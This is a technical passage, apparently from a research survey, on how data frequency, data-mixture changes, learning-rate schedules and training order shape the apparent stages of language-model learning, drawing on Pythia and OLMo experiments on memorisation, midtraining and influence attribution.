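In one experiment, the researchers divided biographies of 10,000 people into 100 groups, made some groups appear much more often than others, and mixed them all into ordinary web text. They then found the most common group on which a model's accuracy was below 80%. The frequency of this group fell as models got larger, roughly in proportion to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of weights. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that were roughly 14 times as rare. Among equally complex facts, frequency was enough to separate those a model learned well from those it did not.

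More surprisingly, frequency had an effect beyond the number of exposures. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues mixed 320,000 biographies with web text and trained models with 70 million weights. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, accuracy was still near zero after 32 billion tokens. It began to rise steadily only when the share was above 30%. At a share of 35%, each biography appears about 350 times in a run of this length. The researchers then trained a model with a share of 20% for 16 times as long. Accuracy was still near zero, though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

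The formula k/(fB) assumes that a model needs the same number of exposures, k, however far apart they are. This was roughly right when biographies made up more than about 40% of the data. In that range, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r, where r is the biographies' share of the data. At lower shares, the number of steps grew much faster than 1/r. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

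Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the loss most. Suppose a fact comes up with probability p within the biographies, so that its probability in the whole mixture is rp. Storing one more bit about it reduces the total loss by about rp, while using the same capacity for web text reduces the loss by (1 − r) times the slope of the web-text loss curve at that capacity. The facts are worth storing only if

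rp > (1 − r) × slope.

The slope gets flatter as a model grows because the model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text. This is why larger models can learn rarer facts. The argument is about the best possible model of a given capacity, so it is better at explaining which facts a model eventually learns than when it learns them.

It correctly predicts that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies. When 1.28 million biographies made up a small share of the training data, a model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from them. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the biographies, each one appeared four times as often, and accuracy on the original set rose to 23.5%, which means the model had learned nearly every fact still in the data. Accuracy was 39.8% with 56% of the biographies, but almost zero with 62.5%.

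Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, with examples mixed into mathematical and web text, so the threshold is not specific to facts about people. If natural skills behave in the same way, changing the proportions of the data can remove a skill from the sequence altogether, not just move it earlier or later. However, the threshold may be sharp only in uniform data. Gu and colleagues expect the transition to be less clear in real collections such as Wikipedia, where facts differ in difficulty and each may have its own threshold.

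### Stages among equally common facts

Language models can learn in stages even when the facts they are trained on are equally common and equally complex. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers only on invented biographies in which every person appeared equally often, and found three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowledge of any individual. It began to learn which city each person was born in only after this plateau.

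During the plateau, the model was learning attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where a fact about them, such as their city of birth, comes next. Zucchet and colleagues tested how much these patterns matter by training new models with attention patterns copied from another model at various points in its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models learned facts without a plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model at first attends to the type of fact instead of the name.

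This is an intrinsic ordering in the sense used here, because the model needs the attention patterns to learn facts at a useful speed. But the length of the plateau depended on frequency. It was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, so halving how often each person appeared almost doubled it. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, although a very uneven distribution lengthened it again. Apparently the model could learn how to recall facts from a few people who appeared often, then use the same mechanism for everyone else. After the plateau, the rarest people slowed the rest of learning, and an even distribution worked best.

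Since the best proportions differ between the two phases, Zucchet and colleagues also tried changing them during training. They trained models on a subset of the people for a fixed number of steps and then on everyone. These models ended up with more knowledge than models trained throughout on a fixed distribution, whether even or uneven. People in the subset appear more often in total, so the gain does not come purely from data order. A control with the same totals in shuffled order would show how much of the gain depends on showing the subset first.

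## Models whose data mixture is changed during training

Developers of large models now routinely change the data mixture partway through training, as Zucchet and colleagues did in their experiment. In these models, p_t varies with t by design, so an order artifact is possible even for broad, common skills.

### What developers change during a run

Meta's developers changed the data several times while training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they raised the shares of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages in the later stages, and cut back on sources they had come to consider poor. The report does not give the training steps at which these changes took effect. Later, the developers lengthened the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, from about 8,000 to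 128,000 tokens. This took six stages and about 800 billion tokens of training data. Finally, they lowered the learning rate to zero while increasing the share of data from the best sources.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes more detail about its OLMo models, including their data and checkpoints. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 7 billion weights on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web pages, and then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens of a different mixture. About half of the new mixture was web text, more strictly filtered than before, and about a sixth was instructions with answers. Mathematics made up 21%, whereas mathematical web pages and proofs had made up 0.6% of the pretraining mixture.

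Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, added a third phase after pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining on 100 billion. In this phase, they lengthened the context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens and trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens. About a third of the text came from long documents and the rest from the midtraining mixture.

Newer models have similar phases. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA switched from a mixture chosen for diversity to one chosen for quality after about 15 trillion tokens, or 75% of pretraining. The share of web-crawl text fell from about 49% to 38%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists approximate token counts for each source in each of three phases, so researchers can estimate how the mixture changed.

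### A mathematical stage in OLMo 2

GSM8K is a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and TriviaQA is a test of general knowledge. The table shows OLMo 2 models' scores on both at the end of pretraining and after midtraining.

| Model size | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| 7 billion | 24.1 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
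| 13 billion | 37.3 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| 32 billion | 56.2 | 78.8 | 85.4 | 88.0 |

Over all of pretraining, the 7-billion model gained at most about 6 points on GSM8K per trillion tokens. In midtraining it gained 43 points in 50 billion tokens, about 140 times as fast.

Someone with only the checkpoints and the scores could easily mistake this for a developmental stage. The models know many facts before they can solve most word problems, and then the ability appears suddenly at every size while general knowledge hardly changes. Children also talk for years before they learn arithmetic at school. An observer might naturally conclude that mathematics depends on language and knowledge, and that the models had finally learned enough of both.

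Walsh and colleagues noticed that the pretrained models were bad at mathematics and designed the new mixture to fix this. About 60% of the mixture's mathematical text consisted of synthetic problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark, with solutions explained in words. The mixture also included GSM8K's training questions, but not its test questions.

Even the format of the solutions mattered. In a smaller experiment, Walsh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K-style problems with solutions written as computer code. Its score on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. In a second run, which used solutions that another language model had rewritten in ordinary English, the score rose to 65.5%. The second run used twice as much text, but in both runs about half of the text came from the web and the learning rate fell to zero.

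Reshuffling the midtraining data would not show that the developers caused this stage. Walsh and colleagues midtrained the 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. Ettinger and colleagues report that a combined mathematics score rose from 12.7 to 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8 in the separate runs. The stage appeared in all three because every shuffle kept the new text in the last 50 billion tokens. To change when it occurred, the developers would have had to start midtraining at a different point.

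A stage that appears in small models but not in large ones could still come from a switch in the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an experiment in which developers included the training questions from GSM8K in the final phase of training. This raised the score of the model with 8 billion weights by 24%, but made a negligible difference at 405 billion, perhaps because the larger model could already solve such problems.

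### Separating the mixture from the learning rate

The data mixture, learning rate and context length can all change when one training phase ends and the next begins. In OLMo 2, the context length stayed at 4,096 tokens, but the learning rate schedule changed along with the mixture. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate had fallen slowly to about a fifth of its peak before midtraining, then fell linearly to zero during midtraining.

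Lowering the learning rate can improve a model even if the data stay the same. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction to move the weights, so large steps keep them moving around a good solution, while smaller steps let them settle. *Index SLM Technical Report* compares three learning-rate schedules, one of which kept the rate constant until a late decay. With that schedule, the loss stayed higher than with the others until the decay began, then dropped rapidly and ended at almost the same value. Only the learning rate changed, although the drop looks like a late stage of learning on a plot.

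To separate the two causes, Walsh and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining and continued training it on several mixtures, including the original pretraining mixture. Each run used 50 billion tokens and the same decrease in the learning rate. The table shows average scores on multiple-choice tests and on tests that require written answers, and the score on the sample of 200 GSM8K questions.

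| Text in the last 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Written answers | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (end of pretraining) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| Old mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Better web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 28.5 |
| The same kind of web text, with instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 46.0 |
| The same kind of web text, with mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 52.0 |

The model's multiple-choice score rose by 6.1 points with the mathematical mixture and by 4.4 points with the old one. Most of this gain probably came from the falling learning rate, since 50 billion tokens is only 1.3% more training. The mathematics score jumped at the same boundary, rising by 23.5 points with the mathematical mixture, but it didn't rise at all with the old one. The standard error with 200 questions is about 3 points, so this difference came from the mixture rather than noise.

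The row with instructions is surprising because the score rose to 46% even though that mixture had no dedicated source of mathematics. Perhaps the pretrained model could already do more arithmetic than its score reflected, and some of what it learned in midtraining was how to answer questions in the expected form.

Ettinger and colleagues also varied the mixture while developing Olmo 3. They midtrained two models on 100 billion tokens each. The first model's data had no mathematics, code or worked examples of reasoning, while the second's had more of these but no instructions or question-and-answer text. The second model scored higher on mathematics (60.8 against 27.5) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside science (69.6 against 78.1). So which ability rose sharply when the data changed depended on the text the developers chose.

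A full comparison would also include the new mixture without the fall in the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tested this with smaller models, and also started the decay at different times after the new text was introduced. In all 19 sets of runs, the loss on that text was lowest when the decay took up only the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training. If developers adopted this schedule, the mixture would change before the learning rate began to fall, making it easier to see which change a jump followed.

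Control models that keep training on the old data mixture are becoming standard. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compares models trained on five specialised mixtures with one that continues on the original web corpus for the same number of tokens, keeping all other training details identical.

When nobody has run such a control, researchers can estimate what it would have shown. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula for the loss on an unchanged mixture:

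L(t) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂.

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to step t, so the second term shrinks as training goes on. S₂ grows when the learning rate falls, and the effect of each cut builds gradually, reaching about 63% of its full size after 1,000 steps. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the loss curve. The formula predicts how the loss would have continued on the old data with the actual learning rates, and researchers attribute any remaining difference to the new data. This takes less compute than training a control model, but it works only if the formula still holds after the switch, and it predicts loss rather than accuracy on a test such as GSM8K.

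### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

The learning rate also affects scores far from any boundary. Walsh and colleagues trained models with four different peak rates for 300 billion tokens. The models with higher rates had a lower loss at first, but the ones with lower rates eventually overtook them. When the researchers lowered every rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens, all four reached practically the same loss. Someone comparing the models before this decay could have concluded that some were learning faster than others.

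*EvoLM* (2025) found a similar problem with checkpoints. Checkpoints saved after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse than same-sized models trained on a complete schedule of 20 or 40 billion tokens. Ordinary checkpoints therefore understate what the model could do at each point, and part of the late jump occurs only because this understatement ends.

Ettinger and colleagues copied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at regular intervals during training, trained each copy further while lowering its learning rate to zero, and tested the result. This took too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. Both methods show a model's development better than the raw checkpoints do.

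*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) examined how a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model represents relations between meanings. During midtraining, these relations varied between checkpoints while the learning rate was high and stabilized as it approached zero. The data mixture presumably stayed the same within each midtraining run, so the falling learning rate is a better explanation for the stabilization than a switch in data, though continued learning from the new text may also have contributed.

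### When the context length changes too

The combined mathematics score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after midtraining, then fell to 54.4 after the long-context phase. That last phase replaced about a third of the midtraining mixture with long documents, so the change in data may explain the drop, rather than forgetting or reorganisation inside the model.

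Ettinger and colleagues tested how much the mixture mattered in shorter runs of 10 billion tokens. The average score on a set of ordinary benchmarks fell by 2.5 points when long documents made up 66% of the text, and by 0.8 points when they made up 34%. The context length was the same in both cases, so much of the larger drop came from the mixture.

Developers also put these phases in different orders. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a model whose developers lengthened the context first and then switched to a mixture with more mathematics. Its GSM8K score was 8.4% after the main phase, 6.7% after the context extension and 23.5% at the end. Across their checkpoints, Lucie learned to handle long texts before it improved at mathematics and Olmo 3 did the reverse, because their developers trained them in those orders.

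### Using public checkpoints

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to study only one phase of training. Liu and colleagues used only the first trillion tokens of each run, and midtraining in the OLMo models starts long after that. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used 45 checkpoints from the pretraining phase of OLMo 2 to study attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. These heads appeared abruptly. The switch to midtraining can't have caused this, but the paper warns that the abruptness may depend on the optimiser, data mixture and learning-rate schedule of that one run.

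Studies that compare checkpoints from before and after a change in the data mixture should mark where the change happens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) labels OLMo 2 checkpoints by phase and counts midtraining tokens separately, so "P2 +5B" means 5 billion tokens after the switch to midtraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* also lists its Olmo 3 checkpoints by phase, but for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model it lists none between step 928,646, the end of pretraining, and the finished model. A line between those two points would combine the effects of a new mixture, a fall in the learning rate to zero and the averaging of three models.

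Those three models were trained in parallel from the same pretrained checkpoint, not one after another. If a researcher plotted their checkpoints end to end, the learning rate would jump back up at the start of the second and third runs, and the mathematics score would probably fall back to its level before midtraining. The plot would then appear to show one model losing and relearning mathematics twice, which no model did.

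## Analysing the training data step by step

Developers know when they changed the data mixture on purpose, but somebody has to search the training stream to find an accidental cluster of text. If the developers have published the stream, researchers can rebuild it, count how often each construction or fact appears between checkpoints, and test whether the counts vary more than expected by chance. They can then plot performance against the number of exposures, check whether jumps in performance follow stretches where the relevant text is unusually common, and see whether the jumps move with that text in a run with reshuffled data. Finally, they can move or remove the text and train again.

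Different research groups have carried out parts of this procedure, mostly for memorised passages, facts and attention heads rather than for grammar.

### Rebuilding the stream

The Pythia models are the easiest to study in this way. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a script that reproduces the exact contents of every training batch. Each batch has 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. From step 1,000 onwards, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the models trained on about 2.1 billion tokens between one checkpoint and the next. They trained on only 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, so counts from the whole corpus would not match their training data. A second set of Pythia models also trained on 300 billion tokens, but used a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. That copy has 207 billion tokens, so those models trained on nearly half of it twice.

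The training software shuffles the data twice. It shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences, then shuffles the sequences. The code in *gpt2_dataset.py* stores three lists: the order of the documents, where each sequence starts, and the final order of the sequences. EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds* provides these lists for ten data orders in about 32 GB, so a researcher with one copy of the tokenised Pile can rebuild all ten streams. Nishida and colleagues had to leave out one seed because its lists were missing from the release at the time.

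It is worth checking that a rebuilt stream is the one the model really read, as Tang and colleagues did with rare tokens that had not yet appeared. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that needs only the finished model. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text they read recently, so these probabilities should correlate with the true training order. They did for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights trained on the deduplicated Pile. When the same order was tested against the probabilities from its sister model, which had read the text in an unrelated order, the correlation was close to zero.

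Even when the order of the training data is known, the mix of data may change during training. According to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader*, the software can shuffle all sources together, or shuffle within each source and then go through the sources one after another, which produces a curriculum. Researchers who use OLMo streams therefore need to know which setting the developers chose.

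### How much the counts vary by chance

Suppose a construction occurs in a fraction f of all sequences, and the shuffle is complete. In an interval of N sequences, the count averages fN, with a standard deviation of

√(fN(1 − f)),

which is close to √(fN) for anything rare. Something in 1 of 10,000 sequences appears on average 1,024,000/10,000, or about 102 times, per Pythia interval, give or take √102, or about 10. Something in 1 of a million appears about once. The chance that it does not appear at all is e^(−1.024), or 36%.

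| Share of sequences | Average count per interval | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Intervals with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 102,400 | 304 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,024 | 32 | 3% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 102 | 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 31% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 36% |

A sequence of 2,048 tokens is well over a thousand words of English, so most sequences of ordinary prose contain questions, relative clauses or verbs that agree with a subject. Every interval has nearly the same amount of these, so the random order of the data can hardly affect when a model learns them. The order can matter much more for a fact that appears in one of every million sequences. Such a fact appears about 146 times in the whole run, but about 51 of the 143 intervals don't contain it and about 3 contain it four or more times.

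Much of a model's early development happens before step 1,000, where the intervals are shorter and the counts vary more. Between steps 256 and 512, a pattern found in 1 of 10,000 sequences appears about 26 times, give or take 5, or 20%, compared with 10% over the longer intervals. Counts of common grammatical patterns still stay nearly constant, since even a pattern found in 1 of 10 sequences varies by less than 1% over these steps.

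To test whether a real stream is stationary, let n_i be the count in interval i and n̄ the average count. A standard measure of unevenness is

D = Σ (n_i − n̄)² / n̄.

If the construction's occurrences are spread randomly, D averages 142 over the 143 Pythia intervals, with a standard deviation of about 17. A value of 200 would suggest that the construction was clustered or that its frequency drifted during training. Researchers who test many constructions also have to allow for false alarms, because with a 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 constructions will fail the test even in a perfectly shuffled stream.

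### Clustering and packing

These calculations assume that each occurrence is independent of the others. But an article that mentions Ouagadougou once will probably mention it again. If 102 mentions per interval come in groups of five, there are about 20 groups. The number of groups has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the number of mentions has a standard deviation of about 23 instead of 10. In general, groups of m multiply the standard deviation by √m.

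Counting the sequences that contain the word, rather than the mentions, removes this problem within a sequence. But a document of 20,000 tokens fills about ten sequences. Pythia's second round of shuffling scatters them over the run. Software that shuffles only whole documents would leave them side by side, and if all ten contained the word, the standard deviation would rise by a factor of √10, from 10 to 32. Short documents are packed several to a sequence. If the software packs them before shuffling, one sequence may hold a dozen near-identical pages from the same website.

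Packing also affects what counts as an exposure, since a model can't connect two names that fall in different sequences. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that counts of pairs of names were about 6% lower within the sequences a model was trained on than within whole documents. Van der Wal and colleagues packed the documents differently for each Pythia seed, so researchers have to count again for every seed rather than just look up where each sequence went.

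A permutation test accounts for clustering without a formula. The researcher assigns the sequences to random positions, recalculates D, and repeats this 999 times. If the real D is larger than all but nine of the reshuffled values, a stream this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the same logic to get exact probabilities for their correlations. The researcher has to permute the same units that the software shuffled. If it shuffled only whole documents, permuting single sequences would break up the documents and make ordinary clustering look like drift.

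Elgaar and Amiri plotted the share of training data that came from each source in the Pile over the course of training. With random order, the shares stayed close to the overall mix throughout. This suggests that broad kinds of text were spread fairly evenly, but such a plot could not reveal a cluster of examples mentioning a single rare fact.

### Position and memorisation

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the position of a text in training affects whether the model memorises it. They expected the model to memorise later text more often. They gave the finished model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Then they counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If position has no effect, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events that occur at a constant rate. For the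 largest model, with 12 billion weights, the counts fit this distribution extremely well, both with and without duplicates in the data. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

But their comparison can miss a gradual trend, because it uses how often each count occurred and ignores when. Suppose the average number of memorised sequences per batch rises steadily from nine at the start of training to eleven at the end. The last sequences are then 22% more likely to be memorised than the first. But the variance of the counts is about 10.3, compared with 10 if the rate were constant, so the fit would still look excellent. Plotting the counts against position would show the trend.

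Kuditipudi and colleagues did find such a trend with a more sensitive measure, the probability a model assigns to a text. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong correlation with the original training order by luck was at most about 1 in 100 million. The effect is tiny for any single text and is detectable only across many. Exact reproduction is a cruder measure. When a text has hundreds of copies in the corpus, the position of one of them can hardly matter, and exact reproduction tends to pick out text with many copies. For this reason, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) separates memorised sequences with more than five copies from the rest.

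*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust tests on finished models. The researchers repeated the midtraining of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model with the official data order, but replaced 0.2% of the sequences with their own documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The official run, which used the same data otherwise, served as the control. By the end of training, training once on an inserted document had made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, relative to its partner. This effect hardly depended on when the document appeared in training.

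The intermediate checkpoints gave different results. Here the effect is the average rise in the natural log probability of the document's tokens.

| When the model read the document | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 of 23,852 steps | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Early documents had a large effect because the learning rate was high, but the model forgot most of it. Late documents had a small effect that the model kept, so the influences of learning rate and forgetting nearly cancelled out. Pythia's learning rate also fell during training, so a similar cancellation may have hidden part of the effect that Biderman and colleagues were looking for. However, stages occur at intermediate checkpoints, where the two influences don't cancel out.

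*Hubble* (2025) reports the same kind of forgetting in a model trained on passages repeated 256 times each. The model's memory of a passage improves with repetition, peaks at the last copy and then fades. Models given inserted texts only early in training remembered them less well at the end than models given them late. Researchers can also study forgetting without training new models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) follows about 16,300 sequences through Pythia's checkpoints up to step 95,000. At any checkpoint, the model has been trained on only some of these sequences, so the rest provide a comparison.

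### Performance against exposure count

If exposure is what matters, performance should depend on how many times something has appeared in the training data so far, not on the step number. Researchers can test this by plotting performance against the exposure count. In the invented example with skills A and B, the model learns A at step 4,880 and B at step 48,800, but both curves rise at 50,000 exposures when plotted this way.

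In the version with a dependency, where B cannot begin to form until the model has learned A, the model learns B at step 53,700, after 55,000 exposures to it. When A and B swap frequencies, the model still learns B at step 53,700, but after 550,000 exposures. The exposure count changes tenfold while the step stays the same, which is the reverse of what happens when each skill only needs a fixed number of examples.

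Merullo and colleagues compared exposure counts with how models represent facts. They studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each, they tested whether a single linear formula could stand in for the model's own calculation:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the model's internal state for the subject (*Miles Davis*), o is its state just before it gives the answer (*trumpet*), and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit one subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as *guitar*. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if the edit worked more than 90% of the time.

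They tested eight checkpoints of two OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and the finished GPT-J model. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects had occurred together. In OLMo with 7 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion, relations consistently passed 90% once the average pair had occurred together 1,000 to 2,000 times. In the OLMo model with 1 billion weights, this took about 4,000. Relations with enough co-occurrences were already linear at the first checkpoint, and others became linear much later.

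This is what a composition effect predicts, and it is hard to explain by training steps alone. Merullo and colleagues say it happens "regardless of when" the co-occurrences appear, but shuffled training data can test that only in a limited way. The count for any one relation grows in proportion to the step number, so plotting its progress against count instead of steps only rescales the axis. The evidence therefore comes from comparing common relations with rare ones, which may also differ in difficulty. Reshuffling the data wouldn't help much, because the step at which a count reaches 1,000 varies by only about 3% between shuffles. Researchers would have to deliberately hold back the text for one relation and see whether that relation still became linear at the same count.

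A model can also answer factual questions correctly without a strong linear representation of the facts. When given some examples, the 7-billion-weight OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the edit worked only 44% of the time and the average star-constellation pair had occurred together just 21 times.

Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms relevant to arithmetic and general-knowledge questions had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint. After about step 65,000, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about common terms than on questions about rare ones, while the smaller models mostly did not. All the larger models had trained on the same text by that step, so the order of the data could in principle explain the shared timing. That is unlikely for the arithmetic questions, because they used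 numbers below 100, which must be plentiful in every interval of training. The models also answered few questions correctly at first, and a model that fails on both common and rare terms cannot show a difference between them.

One weakness of simple exposure counts is that they treat old and new exposures alike. Banaei and colleagues found that, at the end of midtraining, the effect of reading an arXiv paper up to 32 times was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, which supports simple counting. But the effect of a single reading fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 steps and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. If these figures applied to each reading separately, three readings that took place just now, 5,000 steps ago and 14,000 steps ago would have the combined effect of about 1.6 fresh readings, whereas three in quick succession would have the effect of 3. Several readings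 of a rare fact that happened to fall close together could therefore push it past a threshold that the same readings, spread out, would never reach.

The other weakness of counting exact matches is that related text helps too, as Dai and colleagues found for grammar. In the run with inserted documents, which were mostly arXiv papers, other arXiv papers that the model never read gained 0.042, more than the additional 0.023 from reading a paper once. Exact matches can therefore be spread completely evenly while the text that teaches the skill is not.

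### Surpluses before a jump

If the order of the training data causes a model to improve suddenly on a test between two checkpoints, there should be a surplus of relevant text just before the jump. But some surpluses will be there by chance. A construction that averages 102 occurrences per interval will occur 130 or more times in about 0.5% of intervals. A researcher who examines the three intervals before a jump on each of the 67 BLiMP sets checks 201 intervals, and should expect to find about one such surplus even if order has no effect. The right comparison is with how often surpluses appear in the three intervals before randomly chosen steps.

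A reshuffled run is a stronger test, because the surplus will fall at a different point in training. If the jump moves with it, the order was probably responsible. Across the ten Pythia seeds, a researcher could correlate the step of the jump with the step by which the item had appeared a given number of times. With only ten runs, a correlation below about 0.63 would not be significant at the 5% level.

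Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text responsible for one of the sharpest known changes in pretraining, the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head makes B more probable. In small Pythia models, these heads form abruptly, at around step 1,000 or soon after. Chen and colleagues estimated the influence of every training sequence in a period around the change, meaning how much each sequence contributed to the head's ability to continue patterns.

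The most influential 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many consisted of highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX or a meaningless string of repeated letters. When Chen and colleagues divided the period into intervals of 100 steps, they found that the influential sequences were spread evenly across them, with no surplus before the heads formed. The abrupt change therefore came from the model and not from a sudden supply of suitable text.

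### Moving or removing the text

Influence scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining the models with the original settings and data order. When they removed the influential sequences, at most 10% of the data in the period, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they added extra copies, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. The models eventually reached similar scores either way, so the influential text affected when the heads formed, not whether they formed.

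They also replaced the influential sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from other periods, as early as step 1,000 and as late as step 2,000. All of these worked better than random replacements. The heads even continued to develop when the models learned from only 5% of the sequences in that period. It therefore seems that induction heads depend on a gradual accumulation of repetitive text, so the composition of the data affects when they form, while the abruptness of their formation comes from inside the model.

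Order did have a small effect in one comparison. With the smallest model, adding natural sequences a few at a time worked better than adding the same sequences in a block. The experiments covered only models with up to 160 million weights and only a very common kind of pattern, so they provide little evidence about rare facts.

Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training and continued with the same data in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of stereotypes about occupations, all the models became less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun, and the one with 6.9 billion weights went from favouring stereotypes to favouring the opposite. This clearly shows that late data can change a model's behaviour, but testing whether the timing mattered would take a second run with the same replacement early in training.

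To test order alone, researchers have to move text without adding or removing any. They could swap the surplus sequences before a jump with random ones from the rest of the run, then retrain from the checkpoint before the surplus. As a control, they would need to swap an equal number of irrelevant sequences, since almost any change makes two runs diverge. They would also have to allow for the falling learning rate, which weakens the effect of any text they move to a later step.

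### Which text moves the model towards its final weights

Nishida and colleagues measured influence without retraining and without choosing a particular ability. They asked how much each training example brought the model closer to the weights it would have at the end. Let θ_t be the weights at step t, θ* the final weights and Δ_t the change in the weights at that step. The contribution of a batch is the reduction in the squared distance to the final weights:

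C_t = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖² = 2Δ_t·(θ* − θ_t) − ‖Δ_t‖².

Suppose a model has just two weights, now at (0, 0), and will finish at (4, 0). The squared distance is 16. An update of (1, 1) reduces it to 10, so the contribution is 6. An update of (0, 2) raises it to 20, so the contribution is −4. For a single example k, whose share of the update is Δ_(t,k), the formula becomes

C_(t,k) = 2Δ_(t,k)·(θ* − θ_t) − Δ_(t,k)·Δ_t,

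and the contributions of all the examples add up to that of the batch.

They applied this to 18 Pythia configurations that differed in size, seed or both, sampling 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas in every interval. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors during the first half of training and less common later, while literary texts showed the opposite pattern. So literary text did more to move the model towards its final weights early on, and technical text did more later.

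The mix of text was the same throughout, and the sampling gave each subject equal weight, so neither a change in the mix nor the frequency of the subjects in the sample explains the shift. The shift fits Rumelhart and McClelland's defence of their schedule, that what a learner already knows determines what it can learn from next.

The evidence for this shift is mixed. Nishida and colleagues describe it as broadly consistent, but in the models with 70 and 160 million weights, technical text became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end of training. They suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly. No single trend among the highest contributors held at all six model sizes.

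The measure also depends on the choice of endpoint. Using step 140,000 as the reference instead of the final step, 143,000, left the ranking of examples almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997. The correlation with the final-step ranking was −0.17 for step 70,000 and −0.55 for step 30,000. An example that moves the model towards its weights at step 30,000 may therefore count as unhelpful when measured against the final step. Distance between weights is also not the same as a difference in behaviour. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured which examples reduced the loss on particular kinds of text, the shift from literature to technical text did not appear consistently.

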